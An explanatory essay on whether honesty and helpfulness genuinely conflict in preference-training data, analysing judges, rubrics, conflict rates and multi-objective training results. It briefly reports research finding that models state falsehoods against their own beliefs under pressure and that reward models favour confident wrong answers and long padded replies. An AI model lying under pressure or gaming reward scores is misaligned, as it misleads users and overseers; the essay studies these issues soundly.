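# Do honesty and helpfulness really conflict in preference data, or do the judges create the conflict?

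## What would it mean for honesty and helpfulness to conflict in a preference dataset?

Preference data record which of two answers a judge liked better. Developers of chat assistants collect hundreds of thousands of these records because a language model trained only to continue text has no signal about which continuations people want. In many of the datasets, judges score several qualities separately, including honesty and helpfulness, and in many cases the more helpful answer is not the more honest one. Researchers usually interpret this as a trade-off in which a developer who wants more of one quality must accept less of the other. But some of the apparent trade-off may come from the judges, who make mistakes, overlook the same problems and interpret their instructions differently.

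### From two answers to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better response. The judge is the person or language model that supplies the label. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used people as judges in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers chatted with a model built by Anthropic, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the "more helpful and honest" one. A worker who found one reply more helpful and the other more honest still had to choose between them, and the label doesn't record that conflict. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful, but mostly left them to their own idea of helpfulness. They didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with dead links.

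For *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected answers to about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed the four answers side by side and gave each one separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Any two answers to the same prompt then form a pair on each quality, and the answer with the higher score is the preferred one.

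An objective is a quality that developers want training to increase, such as honesty. A rubric is the written instructions that a judge works from, and a criterion is an objective as the rubric defines it and the judge scores it. The distinction between objective and criterion matters because nobody observes helpfulness itself. A dataset contains helpfulness scores that a particular judge gave using a particular rubric.

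The usual next step is to train a reward model, a model that predicts from the pairs how good a response is, and then to adjust the assistant until its responses earn high predicted rewards. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, does without the separate reward model but fits the same kind of curve.) The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces to a paper of 1952. In words: the chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on how far its reward exceeds the other's. In symbols, close to those of the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

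$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), points out that only the gaps matter, so training doesn't teach the reward model whether either response was good. The formula also assumes that a single number captures everything a judge cares about and that it doesn't matter who the judge is. Both assumptions cause problems when the more honest response is not the more helpful one.

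### One medical question, several meanings

Suppose a user asks whether magnesium tablets will prevent their migraines, and the trials are small and have conflicting results. Response A says yes firmly, gives a dose, a type of tablet, and a time of day to take it, and predicts half as many attacks within two months. Response B is half as long and says that magnesium may help some people, that the evidence is mixed, and that anyone with kidney trouble should ask a doctor first. The dataset labels A more helpful and B more honest.

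Whether that label is correct depends on what the two words mean, and datasets define them differently. Honesty can mean that a speaker's statements are true or that the speaker believes them. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system "truthful" if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods and "honest" if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this difference. They asked a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressured it to state something else, and counted a lie when its statement contradicted its belief. They scored accuracy separately, by comparing belief with fact. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty, if anything, fell (−0.60). They complain that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy instead.

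The same complaint applies to preference datasets. A judge who reads response A can't see what the model that wrote it believed. If a halving of attacks really was the model's best estimate, A is a mistake rather than a lie, but the judge will probably still mark it down for honesty.

A second meaning of honesty is admitting uncertainty, which is roughly what UltraFeedback's honesty criterion covers, with truthfulness scored separately. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) includes it under calibration, meaning that an assistant that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. But calibration can only be measured over many answers, so a judge comparing one pair has to guess at it. The easiest clue is tone, which favours B whatever the trials found.

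Honesty can also mean not misleading people, which is harder to score than either of the other two senses. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, retell the story of St Athanasius, who misled his persecutors with a true statement. They rowed up to him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was, and he replied "Not far away" and rowed on. On their account, honesty in speech means cooperating with the listener's purpose, so saying too little can be dishonest, and so can a flat assertion when the listener has a lot at stake. For example, a woman who believes a forecast of dry weather can pass it on without comment to a man who is wondering about an umbrella, but she owes a warning to a man planning a hike that rain would make dangerous. Response A's confidence is likewise a small fault if the user is only thinking of buying some cheap tablets, and a serious one if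 they mean to stop a prescribed drug. Response B also falls short of full cooperation if it leaves out a dose the user needed. The drawback of defining honesty this widely is that it includes much of what other people call helpfulness, so a rubric built on it would find few conflicts between the two almost by definition.

Helpfulness is also ambiguous, since it can mean what the user approves of or what serves the user's interest. Askell and colleagues suggest both meanings. Their short description asks for a clear attempt at the task, which a user can see and approve, while their appendix asks the assistant to do what is in people's best interests. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) adopts the second meaning and defines a statement as helpful to the extent that it improves the decision the listener then makes.

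People sometimes approve of answers that don't serve their interests. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) found that people's preferences among plans for maths and trivia questions were a poor guide to which plans helped users, as measured by accuracy and time. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) is a closer parallel to the magnesium question because it concerns medicine. Clinicians chose between two answers and also rated both on safety criteria. In 19.8% of 5,168 votes, the preferred answer had no safety advantage on any criterion, according to the same clinician's ratings. On single criteria, the figure was between 39% and 46%. These percentages include ties, so the preferred answer was not always rated less safe, but they show that experts' preferences can leave out something the experts themselves consider important.

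If "helpful" means approval, A probably wins the magnesium pair. If it means serving the user's interest, B might win on both honesty and helpfulness, so the two wouldn't conflict in this pair.

### Conflict and disagreement

A conflict occurs when two criteria favour different responses in the same pair. A disagreement occurs when two judges label the same pair differently, either on one criterion or overall. People run these together constantly, partly because papers often describe objectives as "disagreeing". Either can occur without the other, as the possible verdicts on the magnesium pair show:

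| Judge 1: more helpful / more honest | Judge 2: more helpful / more honest | Conflict? | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / A | A / A | No | No |
| A / B | A / B | Yes | No |
| A / A | B / B | No | Yes |
| A / B | B / A | Yes | Yes |

The row with disagreement but no conflict is the easiest to overlook. One judge finds A useful and plain-spoken, and B evasive. The other thinks A's forecast has no basis, so it is neither honest nor useful. The judges disagree about both honesty and helpfulness, but neither sees a trade-off between them.

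In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) define the conflict rate between two criteria as the share of response pairs in which the criteria favor different responses, excluding pairs tied on either criterion. This rate can be computed from one judge's scores, so by itself it doesn't show whether a second judge would have given the same scores.

Merging the labels erases the distinction between people disagreeing about helpfulness and helpfulness conflicting with honesty. Suppose that a hundred labels for the magnesium pair go into training and 70 of them favour A. For that pair alone, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.85, since $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.7$. The labels might come from a hundred people who split 70 to 30 over which response is more helpful. Or everyone might agree that A is more helpful and B more honest, in a training mix where the developer gives helpfulness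 70% of the weight. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases.

### Five routes to the same label

Suppose the dataset did rate honesty and helpfulness separately, and the magnesium pair was labeled "A more helpful, B more honest". That label could have at least five different causes.

The label could be the result of random error. Perhaps B is slightly more helpful, but a tired judge skimmed it and scored it a point too low. The same judge might reverse the score tomorrow, and other judges would err in other directions, so averaging enough scores would correct the label. Language models used as judges have this problem too. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score four answers at once partly because its ratings could vary from run to run. Human judges may also have had no opinion to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research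 to argue that annotators often produce an answer because they are asked for one.

Adding more judges does not remove an error that most of them share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most judges have that habit, a thousand of them will return the same wrong label as one. Bai and colleagues found an example similar to the magnesium case. A test question asked how American presidential elections work. One reply admitted ignorance and suggested Google, while the other was a fluent explanation with errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. Their reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, strongly preferred the fluent reply, and its other confident mistakes on that test followed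 the same pattern. However, researchers had written the flawed explanation by hand, so it was unlike anything in the training data, and the case is weaker evidence about the crowdworkers themselves than it first appears.

An unclear rubric can produce the conflict label even when no one makes a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A careful judge might take "helpful" to mean detailed and "honest" to mean containing caveats. That judge would rate A more helpful for its dosing schedule and B more honest for its hedges, even if magnesium worked as well as A promised. Rewording the rubric could flip the label without any change to the responses or the judge. Even a rubric as detailed as UltraFeedback's leaves room for this.

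The label may also reflect a legitimate difference between people. One migraine sufferer wants something to try tonight and doesn't mind if it fails. Another has spent years and a lot of money on remedies and wants to know the odds. Both can read the same rubric carefully and still rank the responses differently, so whether "A more helpful" is correct depends on who is asking. Pooling their judgments can then create a conflict that neither of them sees. If a dataset takes its helpfulness score from a judge who prefers A on both counts and its honesty score from a judge who prefers B on both counts, the merged record shows A as more helpful and B as more honest.

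Finally, the label may be correct. A gives a dose and schedule that the user needs and B lacks, but A overstates the evidence and B doesn't. Careful judges, whatever their tastes, agree on all of this under a clear rubric. People usually have this real trade-off in mind when they read a conflict rate. The label looks identical in all five cases, so telling them apart takes further information: repeat scores from the same judge, more judges, an outside check on the facts, or a second version of the rubric.

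### The pair and the best possible answer

Even a correct label describes only the two responses being compared. A third response, C, could combine A's dose and schedule with B's account of the mixed evidence. Scored from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and then honesty, A might get (5, 2), B (3, 5) and C (5, 5). C would dominate both of the others, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If a dataset had a thousand prompts, each with a recorded A and B and a possible C that nobody wrote, its conflict rate would be 100% even though none of its prompts forces a choice between honesty and helpfulness.

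The choice between honesty and helpfulness is unavoidable only among the best achievable responses, where any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. Economists call such points Pareto-optimal. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) look for training methods that reach points with a closely related property.

In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve conflicts in preference data by generating responses that beat both originals on every objective. For each conflicting pair, they had models sample new responses under different weightings of the objectives, criticise and revise them, and keep only those that met this standard. Training on the results raised average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness by 2.1 and 3.0 points on one dataset. That suggests many of the conflicts were avoidable,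 although the responses were filtered using the models' own reward estimates, without new human judgements, and honesty was not one of the objectives.

Liu and colleagues give a cleaner but more artificial demonstration. In their game, a language model advises tourists on which mushroom to pick by stating the value of any one feature, such as spots or the colour red. Some true statements are useless to the tourist, and some false ones lead to a good choice. With 30 statements to choose from, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo (both long superseded) were always truthful and generally helpful, and the researchers note that a speaker could be both in every trial. They had to create the conflict to study it, by offering the model a single statement, either true but unhelpful or false but helpful, which it could make or stay silent. A preference pair restricts the judge's options in much the same way.

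Some of the conflicts in UltraFeedback may come from how it was built. Cui and colleagues added a randomly drawn principle to the model's instructions before each answer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which used the dataset's records to study how an honesty instruction changes a model's writing, counts about eleven wordings per principle. One response in a pair may therefore come from a model told to be helpful and the other from a model told to be honest. If their scores then point in opposite directions, the conflict reflects the instructions as much as the objectives.

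Two prompts in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) show that whether honesty and helpfulness conflict depends heavily on the question. When asked for a way to scan files for credit card numbers, a model steered towards helpfulness wrote a usable script that printed the card numbers on screen. When steered towards honesty, it avoided printing them and warned against storing them. An equal blend of the two kept the clear presentation and the better grounding. When asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, the helpful version speculated beyond the source passage, while the honest version stayed within it. The paper presents this second case as a true conflict, but it may not be one, because a response could give the supported facts and label any speculation.

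Rewriting a response can't remove the conflict if the dishonest part is what helps the user. Suppose magnesium takes two months to work, and users who are firmly promised that it will work keep taking the tablets, while users who are told the odds give up after a week. Then no response can be fully candid and still have the promise's effect. Askell and colleagues argue that conflicts of this kind, where only one person's interests are at stake, may be "merely superficial", because people value honesty as part of their own interests and a single standard can therefore settle the matter. That standard would tell a developer which response to choose, but there would still be no response that scores highest on both criteria, so the two labels in the dataset would continue to favour different responses.

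## How much conflict do the datasets show?

When GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, the more helpful response was the less honest one in 18% of pairs, excluding ties. Other measures give different results, even on the same dataset. Researchers have also measured how closely the scores for two criteria correlate, and how much a model's performance on one objective drops after further training on another. All of these measures are affected by things other than trade-offs and can miss trade-offs that exist.

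### Opposite preferences within a pair

Tsoi and Dönmez computed conflict rates between helpfulness and a second criterion in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. In Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, people scored answers to about 10,000 prompts from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It has no honesty criterion, and correctness is the closest to one.

| Dataset and second criterion | Pairs with a strict preference on both | Conflict rate | Correlation, dataset scores | Correlation, new answers |
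|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 21,184 | 2.7% | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 16,340 | 6.7% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 11,256 | 20.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| HelpSteer: verbosity | 15,663 | 22.6% | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| HelpSteer: concision | 15,663 | 77.4% | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 216,157 | 16.4% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 182,000 | 18.1% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
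| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 164,654 | 19.2% | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The rows for verbosity and concision describe the same pairs. The researchers got the concision scores by reversing the verbosity scores, which turned every agreement into a conflict and vice versa, so the two rates add up to 100%. People tended to find the wordier answer more helpful, and whether that counts as a conflict depends on whether the developer wants long or short answers.

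Two unrelated criteria would conflict 50% of the time, so 50% is a natural baseline for these rates. Honesty and helpfulness in UltraFeedback have a conflict rate of 18%, which means they agree far more often than chance, while concision and helpfulness really do conflict. Random judge error moves any rate towards 50%, so it inflates the low ones. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two reward models, one for the quality of a summary and one for its faithfulness to the source. They put pairs of summaries in the same order 43.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance, and the paper interprets the two orderings as almost independent.

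The conflict rate also excludes ties and ignores the size of score differences. UltraFeedback's training split has about 345,000 pairs, but only 182,000 have a strict preference on both helpfulness and honesty. Nearly all the others are ties on at least one criterion. Honesty and helpfulness conflict in about 33,000 pairs, or just under 10% of the whole split. Some of the ties may hide small differences that a five-point scale can't record. A pair also counts as one conflict whether the two responses differ by one point on honesty or four.

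The two datasets differ in their criteria and responses as well as their judges, so we can't conclude from the table that human judges see fewer conflicts than GPT-4 does. Correctness is also nearly part of helpfulness, since a wrong answer rarely helps, and this overlap would lower the rate of conflict between them. A halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression influences both scores, would lower it further.

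### Correlations between scores

The last two columns of the table are correlations, which run from −1 (one score falls as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together). The first uses the scores that came with the dataset. For the second, Tsoi and Dönmez trained a reference model to imitate the preferred responses, had it answer 400 new prompts once each, and scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model that gives a separate score for each criterion.

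Helpfulness and honesty scores can be highly correlated even when they often conflict, because the correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses. Suppose an easy question gets two answers that score (5, 4) and (4, 5) on helpfulness and honesty, and a hard question gets two that score (2, 1) and (1, 2). The correlation across the four answers is 0.8, because both scores are high for the easy question and low for the hard one. Yet in each pair the more helpful answer is the less honest one, so the conflict rate is 100%. This problem especially affects the correlation on new answers, which never compares two answers to the same prompt.

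Conflict rates can differ widely even when the correlation is the same. In the datasets' own scores, the correlation is 0.64 both between helpfulness and coherence in HelpSteer and between helpfulness and honesty in UltraFeedback, but the conflict rate is 6.7% in HelpSteer and 18.1% in UltraFeedback.

### The choice of responses

Conflict rates depend on which responses are compared as well as on the criteria. A strong model's answer usually beats a weak model's on every criterion. When two answers are similar in quality, each is more likely to win on one criterion.

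A simple model gives a sense of how large this effect can be. Let each score be the sum of a general competence, which both criteria share, and a part specific to the criterion, all normally distributed. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two score gaps within a pair, then

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

If the variance of competence across responses is four times that of each specific part, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the conflict rate is about 20%. If the variances are equal, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the rate is 33%. The definitions of honesty and helpfulness are the same in both cases. UltraFeedback's responses came from 17 models of uneven ability, which probably lowers its conflict rates. The same criteria applied to several answers from one strong model might well show more conflict.

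Filtering by length changes the rates too. Tsoi and Dönmez repeated their count with a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) instead of the main analysis's 2,048. This kept only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs, and the conflict rate between helpfulness and verbosity fell from 22.6% to 15.9%. In UltraFeedback, it kept half the pairs, and the rate for honesty barely changed.

### Training for two objectives at once

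If the measures pick up real trade-offs, they should predict what happens when a developer trains a model on both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with a method called multi-objective direct preference optimization, or MODPO. It has two steps. The first trains a reward model on the second criterion, say honesty. The second trains the assistant on the helpfulness pairs, with an adjustment for how the two responses compare on honesty. For each pair, training tries to make $\sigma(z)$ as large as possible, where

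$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big)$$

Here $d$ is how far training has shifted the assistant towards the more helpful response, $\beta$ is a constant that limits drift from the reference model, and $m$ is the honesty reward of the more helpful response minus that of the other. The weight $w$ is the developer's trade-off rule, with 1 meaning helpfulness alone. Across many pairs, the best fit makes $z$ equal to the helpfulness gap $g$, and rearranging gives

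$$\beta d = w\,g + (1-w)\,m$$

So the assistant learns from a weighted sum of the two rewards. In the magnesium example, suppose the confident response A leads the cautious response B by 2 on helpfulness and trails it by 3 on honesty. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on honesty, A's weighted sum exceeds B's by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the assistant learns to favour A. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the difference is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and it learns to favour B.

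The researchers trained a separate model at each of about five weights and used ArmoRM to compare its answers with the reference model's. On HelpSteer, the results matched the predictions. When helpfulness was paired with correctness or coherence, which have low conflict rates and high correlations with it, both objectives improved at every weight. At a weight of 0.1, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Complexity, which has a moderate conflict rate, gave mixed results. Concision showed a clear trade-off, with short answers at low weights and helpful ones at high weights. Even so, at a weight of 0.4 the average answer shrank from 202 words to 84 with little change in helpfulness (0.621 to 0.628).

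On UltraFeedback, the second objective got worse at every weight for all three criteria, although the dataset's high correlations and fairly low conflict rates also suggested that both objectives would improve. The declines didn't look like a trade-off, because helpfulness fell as well in the honesty runs, and in the truthfulness runs it was highest (0.463) in the model with the least weight on it.

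### Length and repetition

After training, the UltraFeedback models' answers averaged between about 600 and 970 words, compared with 234 for the reference model, and in most runs more than 90% of the answers repeated some four-token sequence. The researchers had used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token and tends to make small models repeat themselves. They then reran the same trained models on the same prompts with a repetition penalty and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence.

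This cut the length of the answers roughly in half for both datasets. For HelpSteer the scores hardly changed. For UltraFeedback they rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives:

| Second objective in UltraFeedback | Reference, greedy | MODPO models, greedy | Reference, repetition control | MODPO models, repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.430 / 0.532 | 0.388–0.428 / 0.392–0.424 | 0.442 / 0.535 | 0.544–0.554 / 0.548–0.553 |
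| Instruction-following | 0.430 / 0.515 | 0.375–0.418 / 0.395–0.437 | 0.442 / 0.504 | 0.546–0.556 / 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.430 / 0.602 | 0.409–0.463 / 0.419–0.507 | 0.442 / 0.595 | 0.543–0.553 / 0.543–0.574 |

*Each cell gives helpfulness first and the second objective after the slash. Ranges cover all the weights.*

With repetition under control, honesty and helpfulness scores were both higher than the reference model's at every weight. The weight hardly mattered, since honesty stayed within 0.005 whether helpfulness had 10% or 80% of the weight. Either one model can serve both objectives or ArmoRM's scores don't distinguish between them. Truthfulness, however, stayed below the reference at every weight and fell from 0.574 to 0.543 as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.2 to 0.8, as it would in a real trade-off. But the answers were still two to three times as long as the reference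 model's, and longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong.

Tsoi and Dönmez do not settle what caused the improvement. The second round of answers differed from the first in length, repetition, wording and content, and the same reward model scored both rounds. The scores may have risen only because ArmoRM penalizes repetition, or the new answers may really be better. The HelpSteer results are weak evidence against the first explanation, because repetition fell just as sharply there and the scores stayed flat. But the repetition figure counts an answer with one repeated phrase the same as an answer that loops for 500 words, and the UltraFeedback models' much longer answers had more room for looping. Scores from an independent judge would help, especially because ArmoRM's training data included both datasets.

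The researchers suspect that the apparent conflict between objectives was partly a side effect of labels that favor long answers. GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback correlate more strongly with length than the human scores in HelpSteer do, and HelpSteer scores verbosity separately. A model trained on UltraFeedback's helpfulness pairs may therefore learn to pad its answers and score lower on every criterion as a result. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset, both now old, and a single training run per weight, so it is better evidence that this confound exists than of how large it usually is.

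### Losses after further training

An older measure starts from the damage that conflict is supposed to do. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, called it Alignment Dimension Conflict, or ADC. They trained a reward model on a whole dataset and recorded its accuracy $u_k$ on each dimension $k$ (their word for a criterion). Then they trained a copy further on a single dimension $i$, recorded the new accuracies $\bar u_k$, and did the same for every other dimension. The score is the average squared loss on the dimensions that the extra training left out:

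$$\text{ADC} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \min(\bar u_k - u_k,\ 0)^2\right]$$

Gains in accuracy count as zero. If extra training on honesty raised accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points and lowered it on truthfulness by 3, honesty's contribution would be (0 + 3²)/2 = 4.5.

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Anthropic HH) scored 85.04 and UltraFeedback scored 67.23. Hummer, a new dataset the researchers made from UltraFeedback, scored 8.99. Because the score squares losses, it makes Hummer's improvement over UltraFeedback look bigger than it is. The typical loss is closer to the square root of the score, which for Hummer is a bit over a third of UltraFeedback's.

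ADC doesn't need two scores for the same pair. This is useful for Anthropic's data, where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from separate sets of conversations, so a conflict rate can't be calculated without rescoring them. But a model can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to conflict. The researchers trained on the full dataset for 1,000 steps and then on the single dimension for 4,000, which is long enough for a model to forget what it learned about the other dimensions. ADC also measures only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether an assistant could satisfy both objectives.

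The larger objection is that Hummer's low score follows from how the researchers built it. They had GPT-4 compare 400 pairs and name the quality that decided each one. GPT-4 then merged the resulting 37 names, with instructions to keep qualities with "as little feature overlap as possible", leaving six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, specificity and tone. Neither honesty nor helpfulness is on the list. Before sorting pairs by quality, the researchers discarded more than half of them because the two responses' overall scores were too close, though conflicts are most likely in such pairs. They then put each remaining pair under the one quality on which its responses differed most.

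This procedure may well produce useful training data. Jiang and colleagues report that their reward model scored 71.5 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 68.3 for UltraFeedback's. But a developer who wants an assistant to be honest and helpful still has to decide what to do when a response is only one of the two, and the new dimensions don't record that case. If redefining the criteria can cut measured conflict this much, a high conflict score may be due as much to the rubric as to the objectives.

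### Avoiding the conflicting pairs

Many researchers treat conflicting pairs as something to remove before training. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, call a pair consistent if the preferred response earns a higher reward than the other on every objective. In HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, they found that the preferred response failed to beat the other on harmlessness in 40% of pairs. If the objectives were unrelated, the figure would be 50%, so this is not much evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness oppose each other. It does mean that training on these pairs does little to protect harmlessness.

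They started from a model already trained to be harmless and trained it further on helpfulness pairs. The harmless rate is the share of replies to dangerous requests that a safety classifier accepted, and the helpful win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of the original model, before any preference training:

| Further training on | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
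|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All helpfulness pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs kept the model safe but did little to make it helpful, so filtering alone loses most of what the model could have learned from the data.

To get around this, Xu and colleagues sampled eight new responses per prompt and added the original two. From the pairs in which one response was better on both objectives, they chose the pair with the widest helpfulness gap. Training on the new pairs gave a harmless rate of 84.4% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%, close to the best on both objectives. Across the three training methods they tried on UltraFeedback, the mean of the two rates was about 13 points higher than with the original pairs. The version published in 2026, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective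 Alignment through Reward Consistency*, reports an average gain of 23%.

With eight new responses, every prompt had a consistent pair for two objectives, and only 30 prompts lacked one for three. Even unrelated objectives would almost always produce a consistent pair for two objectives, so this result doesn't prove that the objectives are compatible. Ten responses contain no such pair only if the two objectives rank them in exactly opposite orders, and for unrelated objectives the chance of that is about one in 3.6 million. A consistent pair also needn't contain a good response. If a prompt's responses score (5, 2), (2, 5), (3, 3) and (2, 2), the last two form a consistent pair, but choosing between the first two still means trading one objective for the other.

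Li and colleagues' rewrites had to pass a harder test, since each had to beat both original responses. Tsoi and Dönmez took their idea of a conflict from that work, but measured conflicts without removing them.

Consistent pairs also become scarce as more objectives are added. If 15 objectives were unrelated, one response would beat the other on all of them in only one pair in 16,384. Real objectives overlap, but *STAGE* (2026) tried the filter with 15 objectives and 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts and got fewer than 2,000 usable pairs.

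### Bad data or useful data?

Researchers who find the same pattern of opposite scores explain it very differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, count conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples and attribute them mainly to poor data quality. *VC-Soup* (2026) plots helpfulness gaps against harmlessness gaps, finds many pairs with opposite signs, and calls this "fundamental disagreement among human values". Neither paper includes a test that could rule out the other's explanation, and Zhang and colleagues' definition of a conflict already assumes their own.

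Their 30% is also a different quantity from the 18% for honesty. Zhang and colleagues count a conflict when one criterion opposes the overall preference, and which overall preference to use is a choice about the rubric. In their training data, each pair keeps a label from one randomly chosen criterion. Small reward models, corrected for their bias toward long answers, then estimate the labels under the other criteria, and the method keeps the pairs whose labels agree most strongly with these estimates.

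Training on the best 30% of UltraFeedback by this standard beat training on all of it. On AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.1% with the selected pairs, 21.1% with the full data and 19.6% with a random 30%. When the researchers changed the mix of criteria so that conflicts rose from 10% to 30% of the data, the full-data win rate dropped to 16.4%, while the selected pairs still reached 24.7%. Conflicting labels hurt general quality in this set-up. But the method discards pairs in which honesty opposes the other three criteria, and a general win rate doesn't measure whether the model has become less honest.

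Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, found the opposite. Their method requests labels one at a time, each for one pair and one objective, choosing those most likely to change the model. When they excluded conflicting pairs and spent the same labeling budget on others, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, although only slightly on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

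Suppose one objective favours a response with probability 0.8 and another favours it with probability 0.2. A model that prefers it with probability 0.5 is off by 0.3 on both, and moving closer to one objective takes it further from the other. A conflicting pair therefore always remains informative, whereas a pair on which the objectives agree stops being informative once the model agrees too. For this reason, conflicting pairs made up 29–44% of those the method selected for UltraFeedback. That range isn't comparable with the table's 16–19%, because it comes from reward models scoring newly generated responses, counts a conflict between any two of four criteria, and describes a selection that favours conflicts.

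The two findings are compatible. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a label from one criterion is used as a measure of overall quality, so it is misleading when it conflicts with the other criteria. Vu and colleagues keep each label attached to its objective and combine the objectives during training, so a conflicting label is still accurate for its own objective. Their experiment also can't show the effect of judge error, because the same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results. If one of those models had a systematic error, such as rewarding a confident tone as honesty, learning that error would have raised the score.

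*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.791 between raters on helpfulness. This measure of agreement corrects for chance, penalises large gaps more than small ones, and can be used as an estimate of reliability. Each score in the dataset averages three raters, which cancels some of the error and raises the reliability to $3 \times 0.791 / (1 + 2 \times 0.791)$, or about 0.92. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.498 between helpfulness and coherence. If the coherence scores are just as reliable, the correlation corrected for random error is 0.498 / 0.92 = 0.54, so random error has little effect here.

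But coherence is probably scored less reliably than that, because the responses barely differ on it, averaging 3.63 out of 4. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) fixed a judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed from one another. One common reliability coefficient still ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. If the reliability of the coherence scores were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.73.

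The correction fails for correctness, whose observed correlation with helpfulness is 0.943. Dividing by 0.92 gives 1.03, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. One possible reason is that raters' errors on the two criteria are correlated, as HelpSteer's very low conflict rate also suggests.

The published reliability also depends on which annotations are kept. When Wang and colleagues collected overall preferences for the same responses, agreement between raters was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar annotations for each task and dropped tasks where even those were far apart. HelpSteer2's scores were filtered in a similar way.

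The normal model from the previous section converts these figures into conflict rates. If two criteria were identical, and the gap between two responses' scores had reliability $R$ on each, the criteria would still appear to conflict in $\arccos(R)/\pi$ of pairs. That is 18% at a reliability of 0.843 and 34% at 0.489. But the 0.489 reflects agreement between different people, who disagree partly because they legitimately want different things, so 34% overestimates the conflict that random error alone would produce.

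### A test: ask the same judge again

Comparing a judge with itself avoids that problem. If a judge misreads a criterion with probability $e$ each time, two judgments of the same pair on that criterion differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. When both criteria have the same error rate, this reversal rate equals $f$, the conflict rate that random error produces. This holds even if errors are concentrated in difficult pairs, as long as each pair is equally difficult on both criteria.

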